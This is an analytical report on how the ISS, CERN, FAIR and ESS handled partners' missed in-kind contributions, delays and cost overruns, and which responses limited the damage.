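Brazil took part through NASA and was never a full partner. Under the US Department of State's *Implementing Arrangement Between the United States of America and Brazil* (1997), it promised six kinds of equipment that NASA would count towards the American contribution. The main one was the Express Pallet, a platform for experiments on the outside of the station. In return, Brazil was to get an experiment locker for ten years, 3% of the time at a research window, up to 0.45% of NASA's share of power and crew time, and one stay for a Brazilian astronaut.

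The arrangement commits Brazil to supply equipment and does not set a sum of money. SpaceNews describes the figure usually given for Brazil's promise, $120 million, as a maximum spread over five years. That figure was much too low. *The Flight of Brazil's First Astronaut* (dos Santos, 2006) reports that, after proposals from Boeing and the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer, Brazil's space agency found that the pallet alone would use up the whole amount. *Brazil cancels plans to contribute to ISS* (2002) puts the pallet's cost at $200 million.

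Brazil was also in economic trouble. It would have spent most of the $120 million abroad, so the project lacked the main political attraction of contributing hardware instead of cash. In July 2002 Brazil's science minister wrote to NASA that the country could not afford the pallet.

Brazil then offered a single item worth $8–10 million, its space agency's president told United Press International in a story carried by Energy Daily. The two sides were still discussing simpler equipment in July 2006, according to Space Daily's *Brazil And NASA Reopen Talks On ISS Cooperation* (2006). In a cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2007), the American embassy reported a year later that Brazil preferred to suspend the arrangement.

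Brazil paid no penalty, but its rights to use the station never began, because they depended on its equipment working in orbit. Its astronaut, Marcos Pontes, was supposed to fly with the pallet in 2001 but was left without a mission. Brazil had spent $2.6 million on his training in Houston by 2005. It then bought him a seat on a Russian Soyuz for a reported $10–15 million, and he spent eight days on the station in 2006. The seat probably cost more than the equipment Brazil was offering NASA at the time.

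The partners kept building the station, and NASA made its own carriers for external experiments. ESA, however, lost time because of a supplier with which it had no agreement. NASA had promised ESA space for experiments on the station's outer frame before ESA's Columbus laboratory arrived. In early 2001, partly because that supplier's pallet might be late, the agencies considered attaching the experiments to Columbus instead, which would mean waiting for the laboratory.

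### Nauka's long delay

Russia's Nauka laboratory was delayed far longer than Zvezda, but the delay did less harm. Nauka docked in July 2021, about 14 years after its planned 2007 launch. The delay is longer if measured against the 1998 memorandum, under which all permanent parts of the station were expected to be in place by December 2003. The memorandum does not mention Nauka, but it lists two Russian research modules and a docking module, and Nauka later took over much of their role.

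Russia bore most of the loss, since it keeps all of the space in its own laboratories. The American, European and Japanese laboratories could operate without Russia's Nauka module. However, Europe's robotic arm for the Russian part of the station stayed on the ground until it could launch with Nauka.

### The American cancellations

The memorandum committed NASA to providing a habitation module for four people and a rescue vehicle that could bring at least four back to Earth. Together they would allow the crew to grow from three to seven. But in early 2001 NASA forecast that the station would cost about $4 billion more over five years than planned. To limit the overrun, the Bush administration stopped funding the module and the rescue vehicle.

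ESA had been supplying parts for the X-38, a prototype of the rescue vehicle, and hoped to arrange another barter for the vehicle itself. In August 2002, NASA told ESA that the X-38 programme was over.

A small crew is especially bad for research because the station needs maintenance however many people are on board. Suppose upkeep takes the full working time of two and a half people. A crew of three then leaves half a person's time for research, while a crew of seven leaves four and a half, nine times as much. The real difference would be smaller, since a larger station needs more upkeep, but losing four of the seven crew members would still cut research by far more than four-sevenths.

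NASA's later cancellation of the centrifuge module affected Japan most directly. The module would have spun plants and animals to simulate different strengths of gravity. It was formally part of NASA's contribution, but Japan was building it in exchange for the shuttle launches of its own laboratory, Kibo. NASA cancelled the module in 2005, when it was preparing to retire the shuttle and had few flights left for station hardware. NASA still launched Kibo in 2008 and 2009, so Japan received the launches it had bargained for. But Japan was left with an unfinished module it could not use, and scientists from all the partner countries lost a facility they had expected.

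### What the other partners could do

Europe, Japan and Canada objected to the smaller crew because they had planned their contributions around a crew of seven. In November 2001, European ministers held back part of their station funding until the United States clarified its plans.

The partners had a reasonable legal argument. The Intergovernmental Agreement lists a habitation module among the American contributions, and changing that list requires the written agreement of all the governments. But NASA could stop work without changing the list, because its obligation depended on funding. The American position was weaker on the promise to use best efforts. A government can say it has kept that promise if its legislature refuses the money, but here the administration itself proposed the cut. The partners could not take the argument to any court without American consent.

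The wording on crew places made things worse for Europe, Japan and Canada. They were to share four crew places with NASA once NASA's habitation module and rescue vehicle were ready. When NASA dropped both, they lost that guarantee although they had not broken any promise. Brazil's rights, by contrast, depended on its own equipment, and Brazil lost them when it failed to deliver.

Europe and Japan also had little to threaten NASA with. NASA could do without Brazil's pallet, but Europe's Columbus laboratory and Japan's Kibo needed American power and a shuttle launch. If either partner had left, it would have wasted its own nearly finished laboratory. Withholding money was a more credible threat, but it would have hurt their own researchers and companies first.

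The partners eventually found another way to enlarge the crew, using the redesigned nodes for some of the missing living space and life support and a second Soyuz as a lifeboat. The station has had room for a crew of six since May 2009. Columbus was also late, so it operated with a station crew of three for only about 15 months, and European research lost less than ministers had feared in 2001. The station did not have a regular crew of seven until November 2020, when a new American capsule, Dragon, provided the extra seats.

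## How does CERN limit the damage when a contributor fails or leaves?

When NASA dropped the space station's habitation module, its partners had no common budget to pay for a replacement and no penalty they could impose. CERN's member states have a common budget and can impose penalties, but these cover only cash contributions. Most of the detectors and some parts of the accelerators are contributed in kind, under looser agreements.

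### Cash dues and lost votes

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each member's dues on its average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics exist. The Council sets the scale by a two-thirds majority, so a member cannot veto its own dues, whereas an ITER member in arrears could veto new rules on late payment. CERN's Council can also lower a member's dues in special circumstances, such as low income per head, or cap the share that any one member pays.

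A member "shall not be entitled to vote in the Council" if its unpaid dues exceed its combined bills for this year and last year. The Council can let it keep voting, again by a two-thirds majority, if the failure to pay was beyond the country's control.

The threshold is so high that if Germany stopped paying, CERN would be in serious financial trouble well before Germany lost its vote. Germany owes about CHF 252 million for 2026, so if its dues stayed the same for two years, it could run up a debt of about CHF 504 million before the penalty applied. That is more than a third of the CHF 1,438 million that CERN took in during 2025, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

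The Council can also expel a member that does not fulfil its obligations, by a two-thirds majority. Expelling a small member would cost the others little, but expelling Germany for paying late would permanently deprive CERN of a fifth of its dues. If members disagree about what the Convention requires and the Council cannot settle the dispute, it goes to the International Court of Justice unless they choose another way to resolve it. ITER and the space station do not send disputes to a court by default, so a government there can avoid a binding ruling by withholding its consent.

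These rules apply to full members. The March agenda of CERN's *Finance Committee* (2025) included possible measures for associate members in arrears. The next item was Ukraine's dues, which CERN handles by waiver.

Ukraine first asked about a waiver of its CERN dues on 6 March 2022, ten days after the Russian invasion began, then made a formal request in April, which the members approved in June. CERN Council's *CERN Response to the Aggression Against Ukraine* (2022) cancelled the second half of that year's dues instead of postponing it, so the unpaid half did not count as arrears. Ukraine has to ask again each year, and its request for 2026 came in a letter from its science minister dated 2 January, according to CERN. If its dues for 2023 and 2024 were also about CHF 1 million a year, the waivers have cost the member states roughly CHF 4.5 million over five years. They could easily afford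 that, so the case is weak evidence of how they would cope if a large member stopped paying.

### Detectors and the Resources Review Boards

Collaborations of universities and laboratories build and run the four large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC): ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb. Many of these institutions are in countries that do not belong to CERN. Each country's funding agency, or in some cases the institution itself, signs a memorandum of understanding with CERN that states what it will contribute.

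CERN's research director chairs a Resources Review Board for each experiment, made up of the experiment's funding agencies and the managers of CERN and the collaboration. According to CERN's *LHC Resources Review Boards (RRB)*, the boards agree on the memoranda, endorse annual budgets and monitor money and staffing. They meet every April and October, after a separate scrutiny group has reviewed the figures. An agency that is behind on its contributions therefore has to meet the other members twice a year, but the boards' listed tasks do not include imposing fines.

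In-kind systems also need a way to pay for shared items that no contributor particularly wants to supply. The detector collaborations have a common fund for this. *Governance of LHC collaborations* (Wells, 2022) explains that each agency pays a "fair share", based for example on its number of authors, both into the fund for shared infrastructure and towards yearly maintenance and operation.

Peer pressure has not made everyone pay on time. In October 2007 George Lafferty, the head of the scrutiny group, showed the boards how missing payments for running the detectors had accumulated since 2002. According to the minutes, CERN's *25th Meeting of the LHC Resources Review Board RRB* (2007), there was some evidence that the total was levelling off, but "the problem had certainly not gone away".

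In practice, who covers a shortfall depends on what is missing. If cash dues go unpaid, the member states split the shortfall, as they did for Ukraine. If a detector contribution fails, the collaboration's other funding agencies cover the gap together, including agencies from non-member countries. If an accelerator contribution fails, CERN usually has to deal with it, because CERN owns and runs the accelerator.

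### The magnets that broke in 2007

The United States, which is not a CERN member, contributed $531 million in accelerator components and detectors to the LHC. About $200 million of this was for the accelerator project, according to AIP's *U.S. Contribution to LHC* (2008). The most important of the accelerator components were the "inner triplets", sets of three magnets that focus the beams just before they collide. Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, supplied these sets, with help from CERN and the Japanese laboratory KEK. The LHC needed eight, one for each side of its four collision points.

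The first triplet pressure-tested in the tunnel failed when a heat exchanger collapsed well below the specified pressure. CERN and Fermilab corrected that design error fairly quickly. A second triplet failed more seriously on 27 March 2007.

Supports made of glass cloth and epoxy hold the core of each magnet in place inside an insulating vessel. Engineers had designed the magnets for a pressure of 20 atmospheres and meant to test them at 25. In the triplet, the pressure pushed unequally on the two ends of the core. The resulting force along the magnet's length broke one magnet's supports and damaged its electrical connections. The next day, engineers at Fermilab and CERN separately calculated that the supports were too weak. The fault was in the design, so every triplet assembled at Fermilab had it (Fermilab (2007)).

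The designers had left the lengthwise force out of their calculations, and reviewers missed the omission in four design reviews between 1998 and 2002. Fermilab had tested every magnet individually, but never in the arrangement it would have in the tunnel. A supplier can therefore meet its test requirements with a part that fails once connected to others. At ITER, problems with the thermal shields also emerged only after workers had installed some of them.

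CERN took charge of the repair, and Fermilab sent staff to help. A CERN group led by Ranko Ostojic reinforced the supports with metal cartridges, each an aluminium tube containing a rod of Invar, an alloy that barely shrinks in the cold. Four cartridges hold the core in place from room temperature down to minus 271 °C. The design took more than a month and a half, largely because workers had to be able to fit the cartridges through the gaps between magnets without removing the magnets from the tunnel (CERN's *Spring start-up for the LHC*).

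CERN Courier reports that a repaired triplet passed its test on 13 July, three and a half months after the failure. By the end of the summer, the team had fitted cartridges to all nine triplets, including a replacement for the broken one. Only the broken triplet had to go back to the surface. CERN's *Triplets pass their pressure test* (2007) reports that KEK and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California also helped.

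It is unclear how CERN and the United States divided the cost of the repair. CERN provided the managers and at least some of the designers, and Fermilab provided physicists, engineers and technicians. In June 2008, the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Contribution to World's Most Powerful Particle Accelerator Completed* (2008) announced that the American contribution was finished on budget and ahead of schedule. The repair therefore did not push the American project over its budget, but the announcement did not cover how much CERN staff time the failure took up or how long it delayed CERN.

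The failure probably delayed the LHC by months at most. Lyn Evans, who led the project, told the funding agencies in April 2007 that the machine was already about five weeks late when the triplets broke. His team would now have to cool two of the eight sectors twice, which in effect gave it ten sectors to prepare (minutes of CERN's *24th Meeting of the LHC Resources Review Board RRB*, 2007). In June CERN cancelled a trial run planned for the end of the year and moved the start to May 2008, citing several technical problems. Beams first went round the ring on 10 September 2008, about a year after the team had repaired the triplets, so other work must have caused much of the wait.

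### CERN's own accident in 2008

On 19 September, nine days after the start, an electrical connection between two magnets failed. About six tonnes of liquid helium escaped with enough force to break anchors in the concrete floor, according to Physics World's *LHC report confirms electrical fault* (2008).

CERN was responsible for these connections, and its managers had known they were a risk. In April 2007 Robert Aymar, then director-general, told the funding agencies that all the big components had arrived on time and that the "real issue" was joining thousands of magnets, which needed careful quality control.

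CERN first expected to repair up to 29 magnets but had to remove 53. It refurbished 16 and replaced the other 37 with spares, BreakingNews.ie reported. *LHC's Repairs Will Cost More and Take Even Longer Than Hoped* (Strickland, 2008) gives an early repair estimate of $21 million. The LHC did not run again until November 2009.

The accident stopped the machine for 14 months, much longer than any delay that can reasonably be blamed on the American magnets. Buying and assembling everything centrally would not have prevented the accident. Central control probably simplified the recovery, since CERN did not have to negotiate with a foreign government over who was at fault. CERN also had spare magnets, which are affordable when many of a machine's roughly 2,000 magnets are alike. ITER's vessel has only nine sectors, and a spare would cost almost as much as a whole sector contributed by another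 member.

### Russia's departure

Russia had observer status at CERN but was not a member. It helped build the LHC and its detectors, contributed to their running costs and promised parts for the High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade now under way that is meant to produce far more collisions. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status. On 16 June 2022 the Council waived half of Ukraine's dues, and the next day it announced that it intended to end CERN's cooperation with Russia when their agreement expired.

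The final decision came in December 2023. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Removing Russia from CERN 'helps Putin', scientists fear* reports that, in a secret vote, 17 of the 23 members at the time voted to end cooperation and six, including Italy and Switzerland, abstained. The decision took effect on 30 November 2024. Russia's foreign ministry called it "politicised, discriminatory and unacceptable", which suggests that the government would have preferred to stay.

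Published figures for the resulting gap differ mainly because they cover different things. The most detailed are in *CERN Status and News* (Mnich, 2023), a presentation by CERN's research director to the funding agencies.

| Missing contribution | Size | Who covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts for the accelerator upgrade | CHF 40 million | CERN, which took over the work |
| Parts for the ATLAS and CMS upgrades | CHF 19.8 million, about 3.5% of their cost | Other funding agencies |
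| Running the LHC experiments | CHF 2.3 million a year, 4.4% of the total | Other funding agencies |
| People essential to running the experiments | About 80 full-time posts | Mostly other institutes, by hiring the same people |

The Moscow Times (2024) reports CHF 40 million for the upgrade, which matches the figure for the accelerator parts alone. Mnich told Physics Today (*With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases*, 2024) that the accelerator and experiments together would need CHF 50 million. That leaves CHF 10 million for the experiments, about half the figure in the table.

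The difference may come from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory in Dubna, Russia. In 2023 Mnich described what would happen if CERN ended cooperation with Russia, Belarus "and/or" this institute. CERN later kept its agreement with the institute, so it probably did not need to replace the institute's contributions. If so, Russia's departure left a one-off gap of about CHF 50 million, plus CHF 2.3 million a year.

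CERN set aside the CHF 40 million for accelerator parts in its 2022 financial plan, two years before the agreement ended. Member states therefore pay for the parts through their dues, and CERN can't spend that money on something else.

The detector collaborations applied their fair-share rules differently. ATLAS divided the missing work among the agencies already building the same part of the detector, which required seven amendments to its memoranda. CMS spread the cost over the whole collaboration, although most of the gap was in one component, a new calorimeter (a device that measures particles' energy) for the ends of the detector. The ATLAS method keeps the work with people who understand it, while the CMS method prevents a few agencies from bearing a large bill because they happened to have a Russian partner. Mnich noted that some technical problems remained.

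The experiments prepared two budgets for their 2024 running costs, one with Russian money and one without. According to SWI swissinfo.ch, Russia paid through 2022 and for part of 2023, so the experiments needed the second budget before the agreement had formally ended. Sanctions were already making it hard to move money and equipment, so some of the shortfall might have arisen even if the Council had voted the other way.

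Staff were harder to replace than money. About 500 people lost their place at CERN when cooperation with Russia and Belarus ended. Colleagues had spent two and a half years helping those who were essential to the experiments, or who would be in danger in Russia, look for jobs elsewhere, and about 90 found one. Mnich told Physics Today that CERN had passed on the necessary knowledge in most cases, but "there may be exceptions where science will suffer."

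### Delays to the upgrade

Research Professional News' *Preparation of Large Hadron Collider upgrade will be affected, say experiment heads* quotes a joint statement in which the heads of the four large experiments said there would "clearly be effects" on preparations for the upgrade. When Russia left, the upgraded collider was due to start in about 2029 or 2030, and CERN now plans to start it in 2030.

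There is little sign that Russia delayed the accelerator. In June 2026 CERN reported that it was on track to begin major installation work that July, immediately after the LHC stopped running. Its current problems with in-kind contributions come from countries that are still partners. Japanese magnets are late because of slow contracting and a change of transport contract. American production of crab cavities, which tilt the beams so that they overlap more fully, is also late, and this is delaying assembly in Canada.

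CERN's accounts reflect these delays. It had budgeted for CHF 16 million in special contributions to the upgrade in 2025, lowered that to CHF 12.7 million mid-year and recorded only CHF 6.1 million. The first crab cavities for one of the two main collision points slipped to early 2026, but they were not on the critical path, so the delay did not change the July date.

The detectors are a greater concern. CERN describes the schedules for the ATLAS and CMS upgrades as "extremely challenging". Most of the specific causes it mentions have no evident connection with Russia: sensor modules for ATLAS cracked in the cold, a supplier of the CMS tracker withdrew, and a widely used power chip failed after exposure to radiation. But most of the missing Russian work on CMS was on one calorimeter, which is also among the components with the tightest schedules. Losing Russian parts and specialists may well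 have delayed it. The financial plan the Council considered in June includes extra temporary posts to keep the detectors on schedule (CERN Council's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026)).

### Why the damage stayed small

CERN could easily finance the Russian gap because its member states pay dues in cash. Those dues provided 85% of its revenue in 2025, and the CHF 40 million gap, spread over several years, equals about 3% of one year's dues. CERN could start work on the replacements without first asking another government to take them on, whereas ITER would have to ask. But CERN had no large surplus to draw on, and it ended 2025 with an accumulated budget deficit of CHF 220 million.

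Money would have been of limited use without people who could do the work. CERN has designed and built accelerators since the 1950s, so it could take over all of the missing accelerator parts. This expertise mattered even more in 2007, because every set of triplets had the flaw, they were hard to replace, and the LHC could not work properly without them. CERN's engineers could check Fermilab's calculations within a day and design a repair in less than two months. A new central organisation that only assembled what its members sent would have struggled to do this.

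Russia's share was also small, at about 4% of the experiments' running costs. Andrei Rostovtsev, a Russian physicist who used to work with CERN, told SWI swissinfo.ch that CERN could easily exclude Russia because Russia had already helped build the collider and detectors. ITER could not, because Russia was still delivering parts to it. On this view, CERN's members acted against Russia partly because doing so would by then cause little disruption, and they might have hesitated in 2002, when Russian factories were making brass parts for the CMS detector.

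CERN also had the advantage of time, because its members announced their intention 29 months before the agreement ended and four years before installation was due to start. They chose the date themselves, whereas a partner that runs out of money or discovers a bad weld rarely gives so much notice. The existing LHC also kept running, and ATLAS collected a record amount of data in 2025. A late upgrade therefore delays improvements to a machine that already produces results, whereas ITER can't produce its first results until its late parts arrive.

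### The overrun of 2001

The LHC's largest financial problem was a cost overrun, not a missing contribution. In 2001, during construction, a review found that the accelerator would cost about CHF 480 million more than planned, and CERN moved completion from 2005 to 2007. The overrun was almost ten times the one-off gap that Russia later left.

In a cash system, all the members share the burden of such overruns. Each ITER member bears the extra cost of the parts it makes, but CERN itself had placed most of the orders and could not bill one country for the overrun, so it borrowed. By October 2007, it had borrowed more than a year's budget from banks to pay for the LHC. The overrun was smaller than a year's budget, so it can explain only part of this debt.

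Repayments were due to reach CHF 300–350 million a year between 2008 and 2010. Aymar told the funding agencies that, without more money, CERN would have to cut its staff from 2,600 to 2,000 and could do little except run the LHC. Those cuts would have threatened the expertise that had just saved the triplets. The members agreed to provide an extra CHF 240 million over four years, half of it from the host countries, France and Switzerland. The money was partly meant to make the LHC more reliable and prepare for its upgrade, and the plan was to keep about 2,250 staff.

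## Which responses to shortfalls worked, and which did not?

ITER and the space station had less money they could spend freely than CERN did, so they relied more on responses other than spending. The table compares eight responses, with one case for each.

| Response | Case | Who paid | Effect on the schedule | Incentive left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and reset the baseline | ITER moved its first plasma from 2018 to 2025, then dropped that target in 2024 | All members, through standing cost | Saved no time, but ITER is ahead of the 2024 plan | Partners may expect dates to move again |
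| Pay the late partner | NASA bought $60 million of storage and crew time from Russia | The United States | Zvezda still flew 27 months late | A late partner may hope for cash |
| Build a backup | NASA prepared the Interim Control Module | The United States | None, because it never flew | The late partner has less bargaining power but also less reason to hurry |
| Move the work to another partner | South Korea took over two of Europe's vessel sectors | Probably Europe, in cash | Relieved Europe's factories, but one sector needed repairs | A partner that wants the orders has a reason to keep up |
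| Buy centrally with cash | CERN took over Russia's accelerator parts | CERN's members, through their dues | No clear delay | Partners can count on the common budget to fill gaps |
| Cut scope | The United States dropped the station's living quarters and rescue vehicle | The other partners, in lost research time | No crew of six until 2009 | A large partner can save money at the others' expense |
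| Suspend votes or benefits | Brazil's rights on the station never began because its equipment never arrived | Brazil | None | A partner must deliver before it benefits |
| Exclude the partner | CERN ended its cooperation with Russia | CERN's members and other funding agencies | Little for the accelerator, uncertain for the detectors | Members rely less on partners they may later exclude |

In none of these cases did the partner behind the shortfall compensate the others for lost time.

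Central purchase has the best record in the table, although it depended on CERN's engineers as well as its money. Paying a late partner helps only if the partner is short of money. It suited Russia, which was short of money, but would not have fixed a badly welded vessel sector at ITER.

It is fair to judge a backup by the delay it might have prevented, even if nobody used it. If a year's delay costs €200 million, as in the earlier invented example, a €50 million backup is worth buying when it has more than a one-in-four chance of saving a year. A €150 million backup would need more than a three-in-four chance. Backups therefore make most sense for parts that are cheap compared with the cost of the delay they could cause.

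Partners usually wait when they cannot agree on another response. Waiting can be the right choice if several parts are late, because speeding up one of them would not finish the project sooner. Whether the new baseline works depends on how much room it leaves for problems. ITER's 2016 baseline left little or none and failed, while its 2024 baseline has held for two years.

Brazil lost its rights on the International Space Station under a rule that had the advantage of needing no vote, but the station could manage without Brazil's equipment. Such a rule is fair only if each partner's benefits depend on its own contribution. Europe, Japan and Canada, by contrast, lost crew places because NASA dropped its own hardware.

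### Why governments rarely fine one another

Even a modest fine could change a government's decision. In the earlier example, the small member gains only €1.8 million overall by delivering a year late, so any fine above that amount would make it cheaper to deliver on time.

Once a member is late, however, the others need its part much more than the fine. They are losing €181.8 million, so collecting €2 million would recover little of the loss, and a dispute might slow the only factory that can make the part. The late member knows this and has little reason to fear the threat. An automatic fine would be more credible, but the members would have to agree on it while drafting the treaty, when each must consider that it may be the one that is late.

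A late member may be able to veto new penalties, as it could at ITER. CERN can suspend a debtor's vote without its consent, but only over unpaid cash, which is easy to measure. A late part usually leads to an argument about whose fault it is, and sometimes the fault lies in the central organisation's design.

Exclusion is the harshest penalty, but the project also loses whatever the member had left to contribute. Suppose a member has delivered €60 million of a €100 million share when it misses the date for a part worth €10 million. If the others expel it, they have to replace €40 million of parts instead of €10 million. The threat becomes more believable as the project nears completion, but by then the member has less left to deliver. The project can also lose expertise. When CERN broke with Russia, Beate Heinemann of the German laboratory DESY told the news agency dpa that losing Russian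 engineering skills would make research harder and could cause delays (*Russland fliegt bei weltgrößter Forschungsmaschine raus*, 2024).

Penalties are much more common between a public agency and its contractors than between project partners. NASA withheld fees from Boeing, and Europe's ITER agency collects damages from its suppliers. A contractor has no vote on the terms and usually hopes for another order.

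### FAIR and the missing Russian share

FAIR, the Facility for Antiproton and Ion Research, is a particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt, Germany. The governments behind it signed a treaty in 2010 and contribute parts or cash through shareholders in a German company. Russia's shareholder is Rosatom. Only Germany planned to contribute more than Russia, whose share the German government put at 17.45%, or €252.8 million, in *Umgang mit Mehrkosten*, an August 2023 answer to parliament.

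After the invasion of Ukraine, FAIR cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers because of EU sanctions and wrote off €27.2 million. Russian deliveries practically stopped in 2022. At the end of that year the accelerator was 40% complete instead of the planned 60%, and FAIR gave the missing Russian parts as the main reason. It believed it could find replacements for everything it needed if its members provided the money.

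The German government classified its estimate of the total gap, but FAIR's accounts show part of it. For 2026 the members approved €93.85 million for commissioning (testing the machine and starting it up). FAIR can spend only €77.57 million of this because it treats the Russian contribution as blocked, according to its *Bilanz zum 31.12.2025*. It therefore has to choose which tests to do first.

Russia has not left FAIR. It paid nothing in 2022, then resumed paying, but less than its share of the cash FAIR needs each year. FAIR's managers and the Russian shareholder held talks in 2025 about commissioning and operation but reached no agreement. In 2023 FAIR expected operation to cost €240 million a year, of which Russia was to pay 17.36%. If Russia pays none of that, the other shareholders will have to pay about €42 million more a year or run the machine less.

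The war worsened a funding crisis at FAIR that had begun years earlier. The members raised the construction budget in 2015, and in 2019 an international panel found that the full project would need up to €1,136 million more. The members agreed to build a smaller version first. By spring 2021 the managers wanted another €593 million for the smaller version. A review that the German research ministry commissioned that summer raised the figure to €983 million, and the members saw the result a month after the invasion. Russia's total planned share was about a quarter of the €983 million, although the two figures may use different price levels.

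In March 2023 FAIR's members chose a reduced first stage called First Science. Germany and the state of Hesse provided about €518 million for it, which brought the available budget to about €3.3 billion, according to GSI's *Council decides about progress of the FAIR project* (2023). GSI is the neighbouring laboratory through which Germany holds its shares. First Science includes the main ring and is due to begin experiments at the end of 2028. Two storage rings, a proton accelerator and an experiment on very dense nuclear matter are postponed. heise's *Particle accelerator FAIR* cites a public broadcaster's estimate of €4.3 billion for the facility, up from the €1.3 billion originally planned.

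The other members had no legal duty to pay for the overrun. They agreed on how much each should contribute, and Germany paid first to keep construction going. *Umgang mit den Mehrkosten*, another German government answer to parliament, lists the payments received by March 2024. Romania, Slovenia and Finland had firmly promised €42.5 million and paid €11.7 million, with the rest due in stages until 2028. Russia had paid nothing towards the extra costs, and Germany had ruled out negotiating with it.

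Poland had offered €43.2 million on condition that FAIR built the dense-matter experiment, which First Science leaves out. GSI's *Important decisions on the commissioning of the FAIR facility* (2025) reports that Poland confirmed the money in July 2025, when the members also extended FAIR's treaty by ten years. FAIR has since ordered some equipment for the experiment. By the end of 2025, every shareholder except India and Russia had confirmed its contribution, though India had announced that it would give more. Germany was still providing 81% of the €2.71 billion in project cash.

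The smaller first stage and the German money kept FAIR going, but did not make parts arrive on time. In December 2025 the accelerator was 68.4% complete instead of the planned 88.1%. That was almost the same lag as three years earlier, even though FAIR was measuring against a new schedule from 2023. FAIR no longer mainly blamed Russia, but pointed to long manufacturing times in partner countries and at some suppliers. The critical parts included a beam catcher from India and a branch of the cooling system from Poland. Construction, which FAIR orders itself, was only 6.3 percentage points behind. This favours central purchasing, but some of the difference may arise because an accelerator is harder to make than a concrete tunnel.

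FAIR's most recent setback was unrelated to its partners. In February 2026 a fire at GSI disabled the older linear accelerator that was to supply FAIR with particles. In *Großbrand am GSI Helmholtzzentrum für Schwerionenforschung Darmstadt*, a reply to a parliamentary question from Müger (2026), Hesse's science minister expected repairs to last until the end of 2030 and the damage to cost up to €145 million. FAIR still aims to start commissioning with beam at the end of 2027, using other accelerators as temporary replacements. Equipment can therefore be a valuable backup even if the project did not build it for that purpose.

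### The European Spallation Source

The European Spallation Source (ESS) in Lund, Sweden, fires protons at a target to release neutrons, which scientists use to study materials. Its statutes, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/1478*, limit construction costs to €1,843 million in 2013 prices. A cost book sets the value of members' contributions, much as ITER's credits do.

Sweden and Denmark, the hosts of the European Spallation Source (ESS), agreed to pay 47.5% of construction costs, nearly all in cash. The 11 other members were to contribute 52.5%, about 70% of it in kind (ESS, 2024). By early 2016, 42 partner institutions had joined the in-kind programme, and some were responsible for equipment critical to the schedule. ESS also planned a 10% cash contingency (ESS, 2016), and the hosts accepted the risk of higher building costs, within limits. ESS was therefore better able than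 ITER to deal with problems centrally.

The first big problems at the European Spallation Source (ESS) came from things the project bought with cash. In 2017 ESS was at least €150 million over budget because concrete, steel, staff and earthquake insurance cost more than expected, according to Science|Business' *Spiralling bill for huge EU research neutron project sees schedule slip* (2017). ESS responded by planning to reach full power later. In 2018 the members approved a new schedule because the building for the target was late.

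By late 2021 the situation had reversed. The contractor was about to hand over the last of the 23 buildings on time, but the project needed another two years. ESS blamed the pandemic and technical challenges. In-kind contributions probably account for part of the delay, since much of the unfinished equipment was coming from partners, but the pandemic would also have slowed a central buyer's suppliers.

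In 2022 representatives of all 13 ESS members confirmed that they would cover €550 million in additional costs, subject to approval at home. That is about 30% of the original cost limit, without adjusting for inflation. ESS's *Council confirms important step towards funding of the additional costs* gives late 2027 as the new date for full operation, two years later than originally planned. In June 2024, *European Spallation Source update* (Fragneto, 2024) gave a similar schedule, with the first users expected in 2027 or 2028.

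Some in-kind work was still incomplete long after that agreement. In November 2025, ten years after the members founded the consortium, Estonia became the first to deliver all its construction contributions, according to the University of Tartu's *Estonia is the first country to fully deliver its in-kind contribution* (2025). The other members were not necessarily late, because ESS does not need all of its instruments at the start. Members can also choose what to supply, which can leave some items without a supplier. In 2024 ESS was still advertising items for its first years of operation that no member had taken on, and somebody has to pay cash for any left over.

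Neither FAIR nor ESS could automatically bill its members for an overrun, so both had to wait for governments to approve more money. All the ESS members agreed to share the extra cost. At FAIR, Germany paid most of it as the host, which solved the immediate problem but showed the other governments that Germany would probably not let the project stop.

### Do projects paid for in cash do better?

Ordinary large projects usually run late or over budget too, which makes these delays and overruns weaker evidence against in-kind contributions. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 large projects in Flyvbjerg's data met both their budget and their schedule. Most of the 16,000 were conventional projects in which an owner paid contractors.

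Flyvbjerg found that the mean cost overrun, adjusted for inflation, was 16% for roads, 60% for aerospace, 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power stations.

The scientific projects fall within or near this range. Europe's estimate for its share of ITER has risen by about 140% in constant prices. FAIR's treaty described a project costing €1,027 million in 2005 prices. By the end of 2025, its shareholders' contributions had reached €2,150 million in the same prices, an increase of 109%, for a smaller first stage of the project. The additional €550 million at ESS is an increase of about 30%, though it was not the project's first overrun.

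On these figures, ITER has done somewhat worse than the average nuclear power station, and ESS has done considerably better than the average aerospace project. The comparison is rough because ITER and FAIR are unfinished and their costs may rise further. On the other hand, engineers had already built hundreds of nuclear power stations before many of those in Flyvbjerg's data, but nobody has built a reactor like ITER before.

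Flyvbjerg argues that large projects overrun partly because planners are optimistic and partly because promoters understate costs to win approval. Both could apply to international projects as easily as to national ones. If the original budget was too low or the schedule too short, some apparent failures by partners to deliver are planning mistakes.

### What the evidence can support

The evidence comes from only five projects, and they are not independent of one another. Russia was a partner in four of them, and its invasion of Ukraine affected CERN, FAIR and ITER at the same time. The sample also favors large projects that survived long enough for auditors to study them, because these are well documented. It omits plans that collapsed when governments could not agree on contributions, and including them might make joint projects look either better or worse.

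The comparison is also biased because managers choose responses to suit the problem. CERN bought replacement parts centrally when the gap was small and its engineers knew how to fill it. ITER repaired and waited because it had few alternatives. If the two had faced each other's problems, central purchasing might have a much weaker record. The table therefore can't show how many years a central fund would have saved ITER.

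Even with these objections, it seems fairly safe to conclude that a project recovers faster if somebody has uncommitted cash and the skills to use it. This is because a manager with cash can act while governments are still negotiating. CERN had both the cash and the skills when Russia left. NASA could pay for a backup and for Russian services, and Germany's money kept FAIR from stopping.

The evidence that in-kind parts arrive later than centrally ordered work is weaker. At both FAIR and ESS, the equipment fell behind the buildings, although the same people managed both. But buildings are more familiar and usually easier to finish, and the early trouble at ESS came from the buildings.

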